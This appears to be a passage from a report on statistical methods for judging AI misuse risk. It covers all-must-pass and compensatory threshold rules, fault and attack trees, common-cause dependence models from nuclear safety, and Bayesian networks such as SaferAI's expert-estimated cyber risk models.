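| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 100% | 52% | 59% |

All three models pass a threshold of 45% on every kind of separate challenge, and all three fail a threshold of 55%. The rule therefore gives all three the same result at either threshold, although their success on the long scenarios ranges from 0% to 59%. The scenarios are not simply chains of the separate challenges, and they may depend little on evasion, where the models barely improved. So the comparison doesn't measure the rule's error on a fixed pathway, but it shows that models with similar results on their weakest skill can differ greatly in their ability to carry out a long task.

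### When strength can offset weakness

In educational and professional testing, a *conjunctive* rule requires a candidate to pass every part, while a *compensatory* rule lets a high score on one part make up for a low score on another. A driving test is conjunctive, since a perfect score on the written part doesn't excuse dangerous driving. An exam that averages several papers is compensatory.

A conjunctive rule suits steps that are all necessary and require different abilities. A system that always succeeds at four steps and never at the fifth has an average score of 0.8, but it can't complete the pathway. A compensatory rule that requires an average of at least 0.8 would still pass it.

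When several tests measure the same ability, averaging the scores is usually better than requiring a pass on each, because it cancels some of the chance variation. For the systems with a true rate of 0.85 and 20 runs on each of five tests, requiring at least 80% on every test fails 61% of them, while requiring an average of at least 80% over all 100 runs fails only about 7%. OpenAI's four biology tests for the High level all concern the same suspected bottleneck, laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting, so failing one of them is weaker evidence of safety than failing the only test of a separate necessary step. A conjunctive rule is easier to justify for OpenAI's three cybersecurity skills, but only if future attackers will need all three, as past ones did.

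Many pathways need both rules, one that averages the tests within each step and one that then requires every step to pass. Even so, it is sometimes legitimate for strong steps to make up for a weak one. A system with a success rate of 0.6 on one step and 0.975 on the other four has failure rates that add up to 0.5, so it must complete the pathway at least half the time, yet it fails a rule that requires 0.9 on every step. The product rule also allows such trade-offs, since doubling one rate makes up for halving another, but no other rate can make up for a rate of zero.

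The right rule also depends on who does the work. Gekker and colleagues distinguish a score for completing the whole task from an average over its parts. The whole-task score suits the threat of a system acting alone, while the average suits the threat of a system that helps people with particular parts. If a model can't do hands-on laboratory work but its user can, evaluators can infer little about the danger from the model's zero on that step. To use an all-must-pass rule for this threat, they would have to test the person and the model together.

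### Clearing a system and declaring it dangerous

Evaluators can use the rule to clear a system that fails any step, or to declare a system dangerous if it passes every step. When they use it to clear systems, a false failure is the serious error. In the example with five tests and independent 10% error rates, they would wrongly clear 41% of the dangerous systems they tested.

Adding tests raises the risk of wrongly clearing a system unless evaluators demand stronger evidence from each one. If they clear a system whenever any of five independent tests shows with 95% confidence that it is below the threshold, they could wrongly clear a system that is exactly at the threshold on every step 23% of the time. As with the upper limits for the weakest-link rule, using 99% confidence for each test keeps the error below 5%. They can also choose one step in advance and base the clearance on it alone,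 which needs no correction.

Evaluators don't need to correct for multiple tests to declare a system capable, either, if they do so only when every test shows with 95% confidence that the system is above the threshold. If the system is below the threshold at some step, they will declare it capable only if the test of that step is wrong, which happens at most 5% of the time. This holds for any number of steps and any dependence between the tests. Statisticians call this procedure an *intersection–union test*.

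Requiring 95% confidence that every step passes the threshold misses most capable systems. With 20 runs per step, showing that a success rate is above 0.8 at that confidence requires 20 successes out of 20. A system that succeeds 95% of the time at each of five steps would manage this on all five only 0.6% of the time. Failing to show that a system is capable is therefore not a reason to clear it.

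OpenAI avoided that mistake with GPT-5.4 Thinking. It applied safeguards once the model had met every warning level, without waiting for proof that it had the capability. A false alarm still has drawbacks. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened protections, and it expects the safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work, including work by people defending computer systems.

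## Fault trees and attack trees

The product rule, the weakest-link rule and the all-must-pass rule treat a pathway as a list of steps that an attacker has to complete. A fault tree also includes the choices that many pathways offer, such as a stage that the attacker can complete by either of two routes. To build one, engineers start with an unwanted outcome, the *top event*, and work backward to the combinations of smaller events that could cause it. They stop at *basic events*, whose probabilities they can estimate directly, for example from records of how often a type of pump fails to start.

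*Gates* connect the events. The event above an AND gate happens only if every event below it happens, and the event above an OR gate happens if at least one does. The Risk Assessment Review Group, a panel formed in 1977 to examine the Reactor Safety Study, gives the example of two open valves in parallel. The flow stops only if both valves fail shut, so an AND gate joins the two failures. If the valves were on the same pipe, one after the other, either failure would stop the flow, and the tree would need an OR gate. For independent events, the probabilities are

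AND: *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ

OR: 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ)

The basic events in an attack tree are an attacker's successes. An AND gate joins steps that are all necessary, and an OR gate joins alternative routes. A pathway without alternatives is a single AND gate, so the product rule gives its probability of success if the steps are independent.

A missile fails if any one of its parts fails, so its fault tree has an OR gate. An attack pathway is more like a set of backup components that must all fail before something goes wrong, because the attacker must complete every step. Nuclear engineers have long studied how often backups fail together, and evaluators can use the same methods to estimate how often all of an attacker's steps succeed.

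A *minimal cut set* is a combination of basic events that causes the top event, but no longer does if any one of them is removed. In an attack tree, each minimal set is a distinct way to carry out the attack. If an attacker has to complete step A and then either B or C, the minimal sets are {A, B} and {A, C}. Suppose the steps succeed independently, with probability 0.5 for A and 0.3 each for B and C. The probability that at least one of B and C succeeds is 1 − 0.7² = 0.51, so the probability that the attack succeeds is 0.5 × 0.51 = 0.255.

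A common shortcut is to add up the probabilities of the minimal sets. Here the sum is 0.15 + 0.15 = 0.30, which is too high because it counts twice any attempt that succeeds at all three steps. With reactor components that each fail one time in a thousand, the double-counted part would be one in a billion, which is negligible next to a sum of two in a million. Step success rates are usually too high for the shortcut to be accurate.

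The Review Group rejected the claim that fault-tree analysis is fundamentally flawed, reasoning that the method only applies logic, but it pointed out practical limits. A system can have billions of possible sequences of events, so analysts have to choose which to study. The gates also treat each event as either happening or not, while a real valve can fail partially by leaking. Jackson and colleagues add that the classical methods assume analysts can identify the possible failures in advance, which suits engineered systems better than general-purpose AI. In an attack tree, an overlooked route is a missing input to an OR gate.

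### Dependence at the two gates

For any two events,

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

If the separate rates stay the same, whatever dependence adds to the chance of both events it takes away from the chance of at least one. For two events with a probability of 0.3 each:

| Gate | Never happen together | Independent | Always happen together |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| OR | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.30 |

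A shared skill therefore makes success more likely for an attacker who needs both steps and less likely for one who needs only one of two routes. Shared errors had the same effect in the earlier example of two judgments.

### Counting a shared skill once

The simplest kind of dependence is a *common cause*, a single event that affects several others. Suppose a pathway has three steps that all require the same skill, which 70% of attackers have. An attacker with the skill succeeds at each step with probability 0.9, independently of the other steps. A component test that samples attackers at random would measure a success rate of 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 for each step.

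Multiplying the three step rates gives 0.63³ = 0.25, which is too low because it counts the 0.7 chance of having the skill three times. An attacker who has the skill at step one still has it at steps two and three, so the correct answer is 0.7 × 0.9³ = 0.51. In the tree, the skill is a basic event that appears under all three steps, and the analyst has to recognize it as the same event and count it once.

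If every basic step in a tree needs this skill, the error can go either way, depending on the gates:

| Structure of the attack | Treating steps as independent | Counting the skill once |
|---|---|---|
| Three necessary steps | 0.25 | 0.51 |
| Three routes, any one of which is enough | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| One necessary step, then a stage with two routes | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| Two necessary stages with two routes each | 0.74 | 0.69 |

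Therefore, although the product rule tends to understate success under positive dependence, this tendency doesn't extend to trees with OR gates. In the last row, the overestimates at the two OR gates outweigh the underestimate at the AND gate.

Step scores alone don't show how much of the 0.63 comes from the shared skill. If 90% of attackers had the skill and the step-specific success rate were 0.7, the success rate on each step would still be 0.63, but the chance of passing all three would be 0.31. Testing the same people on two of the steps can separate these cases. In the original example, 56.7% of people would pass both steps, so the estimated share with the skill would be 0.63²/0.567 = 0.7. This works only if the skill is strictly necessary and nothing else links the steps.

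### The Reactor Safety Study's geometric mean

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published the Reactor Safety Study's appendix on common causes together with NRC's *Failure Data, Appendix III to Reactor Safety Study* (1975). It divides the probability that two components both fail into an independent part and a part for each shared cause *M*, such as a design defect:

P(A and B) ≈ P(A)P(B) + Σ P(*M*) × P(A and B given *M*)

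The approximation assumes that shared causes are usually absent. That is reasonable for defects in a well-run reactor, but not for a skill that 70% of attackers have.

The study's analysts seldom needed this formula or had the data for it, so they mostly worked with bounds. Their upper bound was the lowest component failure probability, which is also the upper Fréchet bound. Their lower bound was the product of the probabilities. This is higher than the lower Fréchet bound because they assumed that one failure never makes another less likely.

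Analysts began by using the bounds to check whether dependence mattered. If each of two pumps fails to start one time in a thousand, both fail with a probability between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻³. If the whole system already fails more often than 10⁻³ for other reasons, the analyst doesn't need to determine how dependent the pumps are. The same check works for a harmful pathway. In the running example, with step rates from 0.9 to 0.5, the probability of pathway success is between 0.151 and 0.5 if dependence is positive. An evaluator who would require safeguards at a probability of 0.05 doesn't need to know more about the dependence.

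The analysts took the geometric mean of the two bounds as their central estimate when dependence mattered and they had no better information. For two sets of amplifiers, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being miscalibrated in a dangerous way, the bounds were again 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻³, and the geometric mean is about 3 × 10⁻⁵. In the running example, the geometric mean is √(0.151 × 0.5) = 0.27.

The Risk Assessment Review Group wrote that the arbitrariness of this procedure "boggles the mind". Its main example was the chance that three neighboring control rods, which stop the nuclear reaction, all fail. The study's lower bound assumed independent failures and came to 10⁻¹². Its upper bound assumed that in 1% of cases where one rod fails, all of them do, and came to 10⁻⁶. The geometric mean is 10⁻⁹, but the ordinary average is about 5 × 10⁻⁷, 500 times as high. The group saw no reason to prefer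 the geometric mean and considered the lower bound absurdly low.

The group found an estimate based on operating experience more convincing. A test at a German reactor had found the whole emergency shutdown system out of order, the only such case in 659 reactor-years. That record implied a failure probability of about 6 × 10⁻⁵ each time the system was needed, four to five times the study's figure. Where data are scarce, the group recommended reporting bounds instead of a single number. According to the NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), a short history, criticism of the study was so severe that the commission disavowed the study's executive summary.

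The choice of average matters less for the running example because its bounds differ only by a factor of 3.3. The ordinary average is 0.33 and the geometric mean is 0.27. But the gap grows with the number of steps. For *n* steps with the same success rate *p*, the geometric mean of the bounds is *p*⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾ᐟ², which is the product rule's result for about half as many steps. For the earlier mixture of easy and hard targets, the geometric mean is fairly close at five steps (0.34, against a true value of 0.31) but too low by a factor of 2.6 at twenty. If all the targets were equally hard, the estimates would be the same, but the one for twenty steps would be about 30 times too high.

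### The beta factor

A later approach estimates the dependence from records of failures. Fleming developed the *beta-factor model* at Gulf General Atomics for a type of gas-cooled reactor. Beta is the share of a component's failures whose cause also disables its backups. Samanta and Mitra report in *Modeling of Multiple Sequential Failures During Testing, Maintenance and Calibration* (1981) that Fleming and a colleague estimated beta for six types of component and found values clustered between 0.1 and 0.2.

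Even these modest values have a large effect on rare failures. Suppose each of two pumps fails with probability 0.001 and beta is 0.1. A shared cause disables both with probability 0.0001, while independent failures disable both with probability below one in a million. The total is about 0.0001, a hundred times what independence would give. A third pump barely helps, because the shared cause disables it too.

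For an attacker, a missing skill is the shared cause, so the model fits the attacker's failures better than the successes. In the example with three steps at 0.63, each step fails 37% of the time, and 30% of attackers fail because they lack the skill, so beta is 0.30/0.37 = 0.81. Using the reactor values of 0.1 to 0.2 instead would give an estimated pathway success of 0.27 to 0.29, only slightly above the product rule's 0.25 and far below the true 0.51.

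Critics questioned the model even for reactors. Samanta and Mitra cite Edwards and Watson, who saw little reason to use a ratio of dependent to total failures because nobody had shown that the two kinds of failure were similar. In some three-component systems, the model also treats a failure of two components the same as a failure of all three. The *alpha-factor model* uses separate fractions for different numbers of components failing together. O'Connor and Mosleh call it one of the most widely adopted models in *Extending the Alpha Factor Model for Cause Based Treatment*, and the NRC supports it with a database of common-cause failures. Evaluators would need similar records of which steps fail together to use either model with confidence.

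Samanta and Mitra object that the beta-factor model ignores the order of events. A technician who makes a mistake on the first of three valves may repeat it on the other two, but a mistake on the third cannot affect the first. Attack pathways can have both ordered and unordered dependence, since information gained at step one can help only with later steps, while a shared skill affects every step.

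### Dependence levels for human error

Many of the failures that worried nuclear analysts came from one person repeating a mistake. Samanta and Mitra give an example from the Reactor Safety Study in which an operator tests three backup water pumps in sequence each month and leaves the valves closed on all three. Analysts could rarely find data on how often such mistakes occurred together. Under Swain and Guttmann's *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications* (1983), the analyst instead judges how closely two tasks are related and chooses one of five levels of dependence.

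Each level has a formula that converts the separate probability *p* of an event into a probability given that the same kind of event happened on the previous task:

| Level | Conditional probability | If *p* = 0.003 | If *p* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | *p* | 0.003 | 0.50 |
| Low | (1 + 19*p*)/20 | 0.053 | 0.53 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6*p*)/7 | 0.15 | 0.57 |
| High | (1 + *p*)/2 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
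| Complete | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each formula is a weighted average of *p* and 1. The weight on 1 is 5% for low dependence, 14% for moderate and 50% for high. Even low dependence has a large effect on rare errors. It multiplies an error probability of 0.003 by about 18, but raises a step success rate of 0.5 only to 0.525.

To apply the levels to the running example, keep the first step's rate, convert the other four and multiply. The result depends on the order of the steps:

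| Level | Easiest step first | Hardest step first |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Low | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| Moderate | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| High | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| Complete | 0.90 | 0.50 |

The 0.90 for complete dependence is impossible if the step rates are correct, because pathway success cannot exceed the lowest rate, 0.5. The formula doesn't keep the step rates fixed. If 90% of attempts pass step one and all of those pass step five, then at least 90% pass step five, but the evaluator measured 50%. The same fault is harder to see with high dependence. With the easiest step first, the formula implies that 81% of attempts (0.9 × 0.9) pass the first two steps, but only 80% pass step two.

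Putting the hardest step first avoids the contradiction at complete dependence, but the calculation then no longer follows the order of the attack. An evaluator can at least check that no partial product exceeds the lowest rate among the steps it includes. The choice of dependence level matters more than this correction. In the original order, low dependence gives 0.17 and high dependence gives 0.41, and an evaluator cannot tell from the step scores which is right.

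In 2021, the NRC issued a newer method in which analysts examine how failure at one action changes the conditions for the next, instead of choosing a level of dependence directly. The equivalent for an attack pathway is to identify what success at one step provides, such as information or saved time, and then test the next step with and without it.

### Gates in a proposal for AI safety thresholds

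Anterola and colleagues, who propose common danger thresholds for AI developers, use gates for both cyber and biological attacks. Their cyber model treats entry into a network as an OR gate, because an attacker can get in by more than one route, and joins the phases of an attack with an AND gate. For one type of attack on a company, they multiply eight phase probabilities:

1 × 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.70 × 0.65 × 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.084

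Anterola and colleagues use the product only to illustrate the structure and leave it out of their estimates of harm. The numbers come from a SaferAI study of a different type of attack. When they varied the two phases that seem hardest for AI systems, the product ranged from about 0.05 to 0.12.

They define each phase probability as conditional on success in all earlier phases, so the formula is the chain rule and is exact. Yet they also say that the model neglects correlation between stages and doesn't adjust the probabilities for the attacker's skill. True conditional probabilities would already include any correlation, so both statements can hold only if the numbers don't fully match their definition. An expert asked about a late phase may picture a typical attacker instead of one who has completed every earlier phase, which would make the estimate closer to the success rate for that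 phase alone.

If all eight numbers were separate rates, positive dependence could raise the result from 0.084 to at most 0.5, the lowest of the eight. This is still below the 0.60 that Anterola and colleagues take from tests on a simulated network, so neglected correlation alone cannot explain the difference. At least some of the phase probabilities must be too low for the system and network in those tests.

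Their biological model instead conditions each stage's probability on the type of attacker and on success at earlier stages, so the later probabilities already reflect the laboratory skill a team uses throughout. This definition is sound, but they provide no stage probabilities for it. Specifying the type of attacker accounts only for differences between types. Two teams with similar training can still differ in skill, which keeps success at one stage correlated with success at others.

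They also argue that analysts understate the chance of success when they assign one small factor to a stage that has several routes. This is correct if the factor describes only one route, since the attacker may succeed by another. If the factor already describes the chance of completing the stage by any route, adding an OR gate would count the alternatives twice.

How much the alternatives add depends on whether they tend to fail together. The formula for alternatives assumes independence, which gave 0.49 for the three routes at 0.2 in the earlier example. Suppose instead that all three routes need a skill that 40% of attackers have, and that an attacker with the skill succeeds on each route independently half the time. Each route still has a success rate of 0.2, but the chance of completing the stage is 0.4 × (1 − 0.5³) = 0.35. If the routes always succeed or fail together, the chance is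 0.2 and the alternatives add nothing. Alternatives also help only if the attacker has the time and resources to try more than one.

The same problem affects their total for cyber harm, which adds up ten types of attack as if they were separate. One type can enable another, as when stolen passwords lead to a larger intrusion. Anterola and colleagues suggest that a more developed model should use an attack tree or a causal graph and weight each final outcome by its joint probability. An analyst would then need to estimate how the shared events affect each outcome, because the gates alone don't provide those numbers.

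## Bayesian networks

An analyst with an attack tree must still decide how often its events happen together. A Bayesian network models this by including the causes that the events share. Each *node* is a variable, such as an attacker's skill or the outcome of a step. Arrows run to a node from its *parents*, the variables that directly influence it, and a table lists the node's probabilities for every combination of its parents' values. A *root node* has no parents, so its table lists a single set of probabilities. Multiplying the matching entry from each table gives the probability of any full combination of values.

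### A network with one skill node

Suppose a pathway has three necessary steps, and 40% of attackers have high skill while the rest have low skill. The network has one root node for skill, with an arrow to each of the three steps:

| | High skill (40% of attackers) | Low skill (60% of attackers) | Average attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.66 |
| Step 2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.50 |
| Step 3 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.34 |
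| **All three steps** | **0.504** | **0.015** | **0.211** |

The analyst supplies the step rates for each skill level. A component test on randomly chosen attackers would measure the average rates. The product rule multiplies those averages and gives 0.112, about half the true figure.

No arrows connect the steps, so they are independent for an attacker of known skill. For a highly skilled attacker, the chance of passing step two is 0.8 whatever happened at step one. If the analyst doesn't know the attacker's skill, success at step one is evidence of high skill, which raises the estimated chance of success at the later steps.

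By Bayes' rule, the probability that an attacker who has passed step one is highly skilled is

0.4 × 0.9 / 0.66 = 0.55

The analyst can then use 0.55 in place of 0.4 and recalculate everything else:

| Observed so far | High skill | Passes step 2 | Passes step 3 | Completes the pathway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.21 |
| Step 1 succeeded | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.32 |
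| Steps 1 and 2 succeeded | 0.76 | – | 0.56 | 0.56 |

The product rule doesn't use a success to update the probabilities of the remaining steps. After step one succeeds, the rule drops that step and gives 0.50 × 0.34 = 0.17, when the true chance of finishing is 0.32.

Analysts can also reason backward from results to skill. If an attacker has completed the whole pathway, the probability of high skill rises from 40% to 96%. If an attacker instead fails a separate test of step one, the probability of high skill falls from 40% to 12%, and the estimated probability of success at step two drops from 0.50 to 0.36.

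The average rates alone aren't enough to fill in the rest of the table, because they are also consistent with skill making no difference at any step, in which case pathway success would be 0.112. The extra information has to come from tests that record who or what succeeded at several steps, or from expert judgment.

### SaferAI's nine cyber models

SaferAI, an AI risk management nonprofit, relied mostly on judgment. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, December 2025) presents Bayesian networks for nine cyberattack scenarios, ranging from email fraud by amateurs to espionage by a leading state. Each network estimates yearly economic damage by multiplying the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success.

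The steps come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' behavior into 14 tactics. The researchers included a tactic only if failing at it would end the attack. They decided against a detailed attack tree because a tree for one computer network wouldn't represent the variety of real targets, and because experts would have had to estimate too many numbers.

The Bayesian network represents AI capability with two benchmarks. Cybench has 40 capture-the-flag puzzles, and BountyBench uses real software flaws from programs that pay people to report them. Each benchmark is a root node whose value is the hardest task the AI can solve. This assumes that an AI that solves one task also solves every easier one.

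Real models don't solve tasks strictly in order of difficulty. For BountyBench, the researchers rank the tasks by difficulty, add up the ranks of the tasks a model solved, and find how many of the easiest tasks would give nearly the same total. For example, a model that solved tasks 1, 5 and 10 has a total of 16. Tasks 1 to 5 add up to 15, so the network treats the model as able to solve everything up to task 5.

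Experts then estimate how an AI at each level would affect each part of the attack. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure. For every estimate, an expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies between those two. The experts discuss their answers and then estimate again.

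Collecting expert estimates is slow. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They covered only one scenario, ransomware attacks on smaller companies, which had ten factors to estimate at five levels of AI capability. Each expert therefore made 50 estimates per round. To save effort, they did not estimate the effect of AI on steps that already succeeded at least 85% of the time without it.

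For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulate the answers of five different cybersecurity specialists. One human expert checked the results for implausible values.

### From expert ranges to one estimate

The researchers convert each expert's answers about a probability into a *beta distribution*, a flexible curve between 0 and 1. They treat the best guess as the curve's peak because experts tend to report the value they consider most likely, not the average. A beta distribution that peaks at 0.2 can have an average of 0.29, so multiplying best guesses can give a misleading result. For quantities such as the number of attackers, they use a related distribution with adjustable limits.

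A computer then combines the factors by *Monte Carlo simulation*, repeating the calculation many times with randomly drawn inputs. Each time, it picks one expert and draws a value for every factor from that expert's distributions. Taking all the values from one expert preserves the link between that person's answers. Suppose one expert gives each of three steps a probability of 0.9 and another gives each 0.5. Multiplying each expert's probabilities and then averaging the two products gives 0.43, while averaging the two experts' probabilities at each step and then multiplying gives 0.34.

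Sampling one expert at a time accounts for correlated opinions, which are different from correlated steps. If each of the two experts believed that every attempt faced the same odds, this method would correctly represent their disagreement but wouldn't add any dependence between the steps of an attempt.

The method also draws each of an expert's factors separately. An expert who overestimates companies' defenses at one step may well do so at every step, but separate draws let these errors cancel out, which makes the range for pathway success too narrow.

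### Human and simulated experts

For the one scenario that both groups estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away. But their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. The two groups' estimates of the increase in total damage could differ by more than a factor of ten.

The close match on probabilities is encouraging for estimates of pathway success, but multiplying five estimates that are each 6% lower gives a product 27% lower. Both groups could also be wrong, since nobody has measured the true values.

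The simulated experts also sometimes predicted, illogically, that an AI able to solve harder tasks would help less, even when it could solve all the easier ones too. They agreed with one another more than the human experts did, possibly because one model played all five roles. One human expert mistakenly gave an estimate that was a third of the figure for attackers without AI, apparently having overlooked that figure.

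With the AI of October 2025, estimated damage was higher than without AI in seven of the nine scenarios, but lower for espionage and for ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts argued that AI tools could hinder skilled attackers, but part of the drop came from the shape of their ranges. Some of the estimates without AI had a long tail of high values, which raises the average. The simulated experts gave narrower, more symmetric ranges, so the average could fall even where they predicted that AI would make little difference.

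Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures, but they think the models can still help with comparisons, such as deciding which risks to address first. The problem with the ranges affects comparisons too, though, because it lowered the estimates for some scenarios more than others.

In the methodology paper, Murray and colleagues report that they also tried to check the expert review by secretly changing three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one reviewer, who objected to all three. This suggests that a careful reviewer can spot altered numbers, but they tested only one person, and the result doesn't show that the unaltered numbers were accurate.

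### Conditioning on the previous tactic

The chain rule requires the probability of each step given success at all earlier steps. The SaferAI researchers asked for the probability of each tactic given success at only the previous one. They argue that this does not change the probability of the whole attack, because the attack fails if any tactic fails.

The three-step network is a counterexample. There too, failing any step means failing the pathway. Among attackers who would pass step two, whether or not they would pass step one, 48% pass step three. Among those who pass both earlier steps, the figure is 56%. Conditioning only on the previous step therefore gives

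0.66 × 0.573 × 0.484 = 0.183

instead of 0.211. This is better than the product rule's 0.112, because it includes the dependence between neighboring steps, but it misses the evidence about skill that builds up over several successes.

The shortcut is exact if success at a tactic implies success at every earlier tactic, as when attackers can attempt each tactic only after passing all the earlier ones. It is also exact if, once the previous result is known, the results before it provide no further information about the next one. That condition usually fails when the tactics rely on a shared skill.

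The error grows with the length of the pathway. For the earlier mixture of easy and hard targets, with step rates of 0.9 and 0.5, the results are:

| Steps | Product rule | Conditioning on the previous step only | True pathway success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 0.028 | 0.057 | 0.17 |
| 20 | 0.0008 | 0.004 | 0.061 |

It is unclear whether the SaferAI tactics meet the condition for exactness. Murray and colleagues write that the order of tactics in the formula may differ from their order in the attack, and that one estimate may cover several uses of the same tactic. Success at a tactic therefore doesn't guarantee success at those listed before it. But the methodology paper describes the estimates as conditional on the success of "previous steps", which would be correct if it means all previous steps.

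In practice, the result depends on what the experts imagined. An expert who pictures an attacker already deep inside a company's network may give the right conditional probability regardless of the formula. But people often adjust their estimates too little for earlier successes, as critics of the multiple-stage fallacy point out.

The reasons given for the estimates without AI provide some indication of whether they are conditional on earlier steps succeeding. In the ransomware scenario, nine steps have probabilities between 50% and 90%, which multiply to 6.4%. Some of the reasons consider what an attacker has gained from earlier steps, such as access rights, but they are less thorough about what earlier successes reveal about the target. Three of the steps rely on the same estimate that about half of companies have advanced detection software. A company that has failed to stop the first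 of these steps is less likely to have such software, so the share should be lower for the other two. The reasoning doesn't make this adjustment, which suggests that those estimates are closer to separate rates than to fully conditional ones.

### What a benchmark score explains

The researchers also argue that conditioning on benchmark scores helps capture correlation between steps. This is partly right, because fixing the score removes the correlation that comes from differences in skill between AI models, just as fixing the attacker's skill makes the steps in the small network independent.

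A score does this fully only if it measures everything the steps share. Suppose that in the three-step network the analyst can't observe skill but has the result of a test that 80% of highly skilled attackers and 20% of the others pass. Multiplying the step rates separately for those who pass and those who fail, then averaging the two products, gives 0.145. The true probability is 0.211, and the product rule without the test gives 0.112, so this fairly good test removes only about a third of the error.

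Some causes of correlation are unrelated to the AI's ability, such as the difficulty of the target. In the earlier mixture of easy and hard targets, even with an exact benchmark score for the AI, the product rule would still estimate success over five steps at 0.17, when true pathway success is 0.31. Other causes that a benchmark score doesn't measure are whether the agent made a good plan at the start of a particular run and how skilled the human attacker using it is. Each scenario specifies a type of attacker, but this removes only some of the variation in human skill.

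The benchmarks also fit some steps poorly. Murray and colleagues found no suitable benchmark for manipulating people, and they link ransom negotiations to Cybench, though they acknowledge it isn't ideal. Conditioning on a benchmark score can't account for a relevant skill that the benchmark doesn't measure.

Cybench and BountyBench are separate root nodes, so their scores are independent unless the analyst gives them a common parent. This doesn't affect the published results, which use a fixed score for each benchmark. But an analyst who entered a range of possible scores for a future model would be assuming that a high score on one benchmark doesn't make a high score on the other more likely, even though strong models tend to do well on both.

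### Copulas and the limits the researchers state

If an analyst believes that steps are correlated but can't identify the cause, they can use a *copula*, a function that combines separate distributions into a joint distribution without changing any of them. The earlier model with hidden normal scores uses a *Gaussian copula*. For two steps with success rates of 0.5 each, a correlation of 0.5 between the hidden scores raises the chance of passing both from 0.25 to 0.33.

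In the methodology paper, Murray and colleagues recommend a parent node when the shared cause is known, such as an attacker's skill, and mention copulas for when it isn't. They left copulas out of the cyber models for simplicity. This is reasonable when nobody has measured the correlations, but it is equivalent to setting the remaining correlation to zero. Although the method allows a node for skill, the only root nodes described for the cyber models are the benchmark scores.

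The researchers acknowledge that their network has too few parameters to answer every question. For instance, it can't give the probability of success at one tactic after success at another, which is the kind of update that made the three-step network useful. For pathway success alone, the SaferAI structure is equivalent to multiplying a chain of probabilities, and its accuracy depends on how well the experts conditioned them.

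Another limit is treating each step as either a success or a failure. Real successes vary in quality, and a poor one can make several later steps harder. Suppose an attacker passes step one cleanly 40% of the time, passes it but leaves traces 40% of the time, and fails 20% of the time. The next two steps each succeed with probability 0.8 after a clean success and 0.3 after one that leaves traces. The chance of completing all three steps is 0.29. An analyst who records only that step one succeeded, and uses the average of 0.55 for both later steps, gets 0.24. The quality of the first success affects both later steps, as a shared skill would, but it is determined during the attempt.

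The models also treat some quantities as independent that probably aren't. For example, attacks that succeed more often are likely to attract more attackers, but the models don't include this link. Suppose there is an equal chance of having 10 attackers with a 5% success rate or 20 attackers with a 15% success rate, and each attacker makes one attempt. The expected number of successes is 1.75, but multiplying the average number of attackers by the average success rate gives 1.5.

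### A network for cyber thresholds

A month after SaferAI published its models, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley proposed using Bayesian networks for a different purpose: to estimate how close AI is to causing an intolerable level of cyber risk (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026, *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*). Most AI developers' thresholds rely on vague terms such as "meaningful" help for attackers. The Berkeley researchers would break such a threshold into measurable variables and calculate the probability that risk is low, medium, high or intolerable.

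In their phishing example, one part of the network covers the attacker's side, including how well AI writes, and another covers defenses, such as email filters. Both influence whether an employee opens a malicious message. The SaferAI models don't explicitly include defenders' responses to AI. The Berkeley network would also allow more than two values per node. Jackson and colleagues repeat SaferAI's warning that success-or-failure nodes can leave out partial success.

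One proposal is to combine expert opinion with data by treating each expert's estimate as an imaginary sample. For example, an estimate of 0.6 with a weight of ten observations counts as 6 successes in 10 attempts. Adding a real test with 2 successes in 10 attempts gives 8 in 20, or 0.4. The expert's opinion matters less as more data arrive. However, the weight is itself a judgment, and an overconfident expert could slow the correction.

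The phishing network is an illustration with no numerical estimate of risk, so it can't be used to check SaferAI's results. The Berkeley researchers write that there is no standard method yet for turning evaluation results into probabilities. They suggest several checks on a finished network, including whether it predicts new incidents from earlier data.

They favor Bayesian networks partly because these can produce meaningful results from little data, while Monte Carlo simulations typically need historical records. This overstates the difference, since SaferAI runs Monte Carlo simulations inside its Bayesian networks with inputs from expert judgment. With little data, either approach mostly reflects what the experts believe, but a Bayesian network at least makes those beliefs explicit, so critics can see which number they disagree with.

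### How much detail is worth adding

More detailed networks need more numbers. For a pathway with nine steps, the counts are:

| Model | Probabilities or correlations needed |
|---|---|
| Product rule | 9 |
| Chain rule, with each step conditional on all earlier successes | 9 |
| Step rates and one latent correlation | 10 |
| One shared factor with two levels | 19 |
| Two shared factors with two levels each | 38 |
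| Every combination of successes and failures | 511 |

The chain rule is exact and needs no more numbers than the product rule. If experts could reliably estimate the probability of each step given success at all earlier ones, they could calculate pathway success without a skill node. But it is hard to imagine what kind of attacker and target would remain after eight successes. Estimating a step separately for strong and weak targets may be easier, and the network then calculates the mix of targets that remains.

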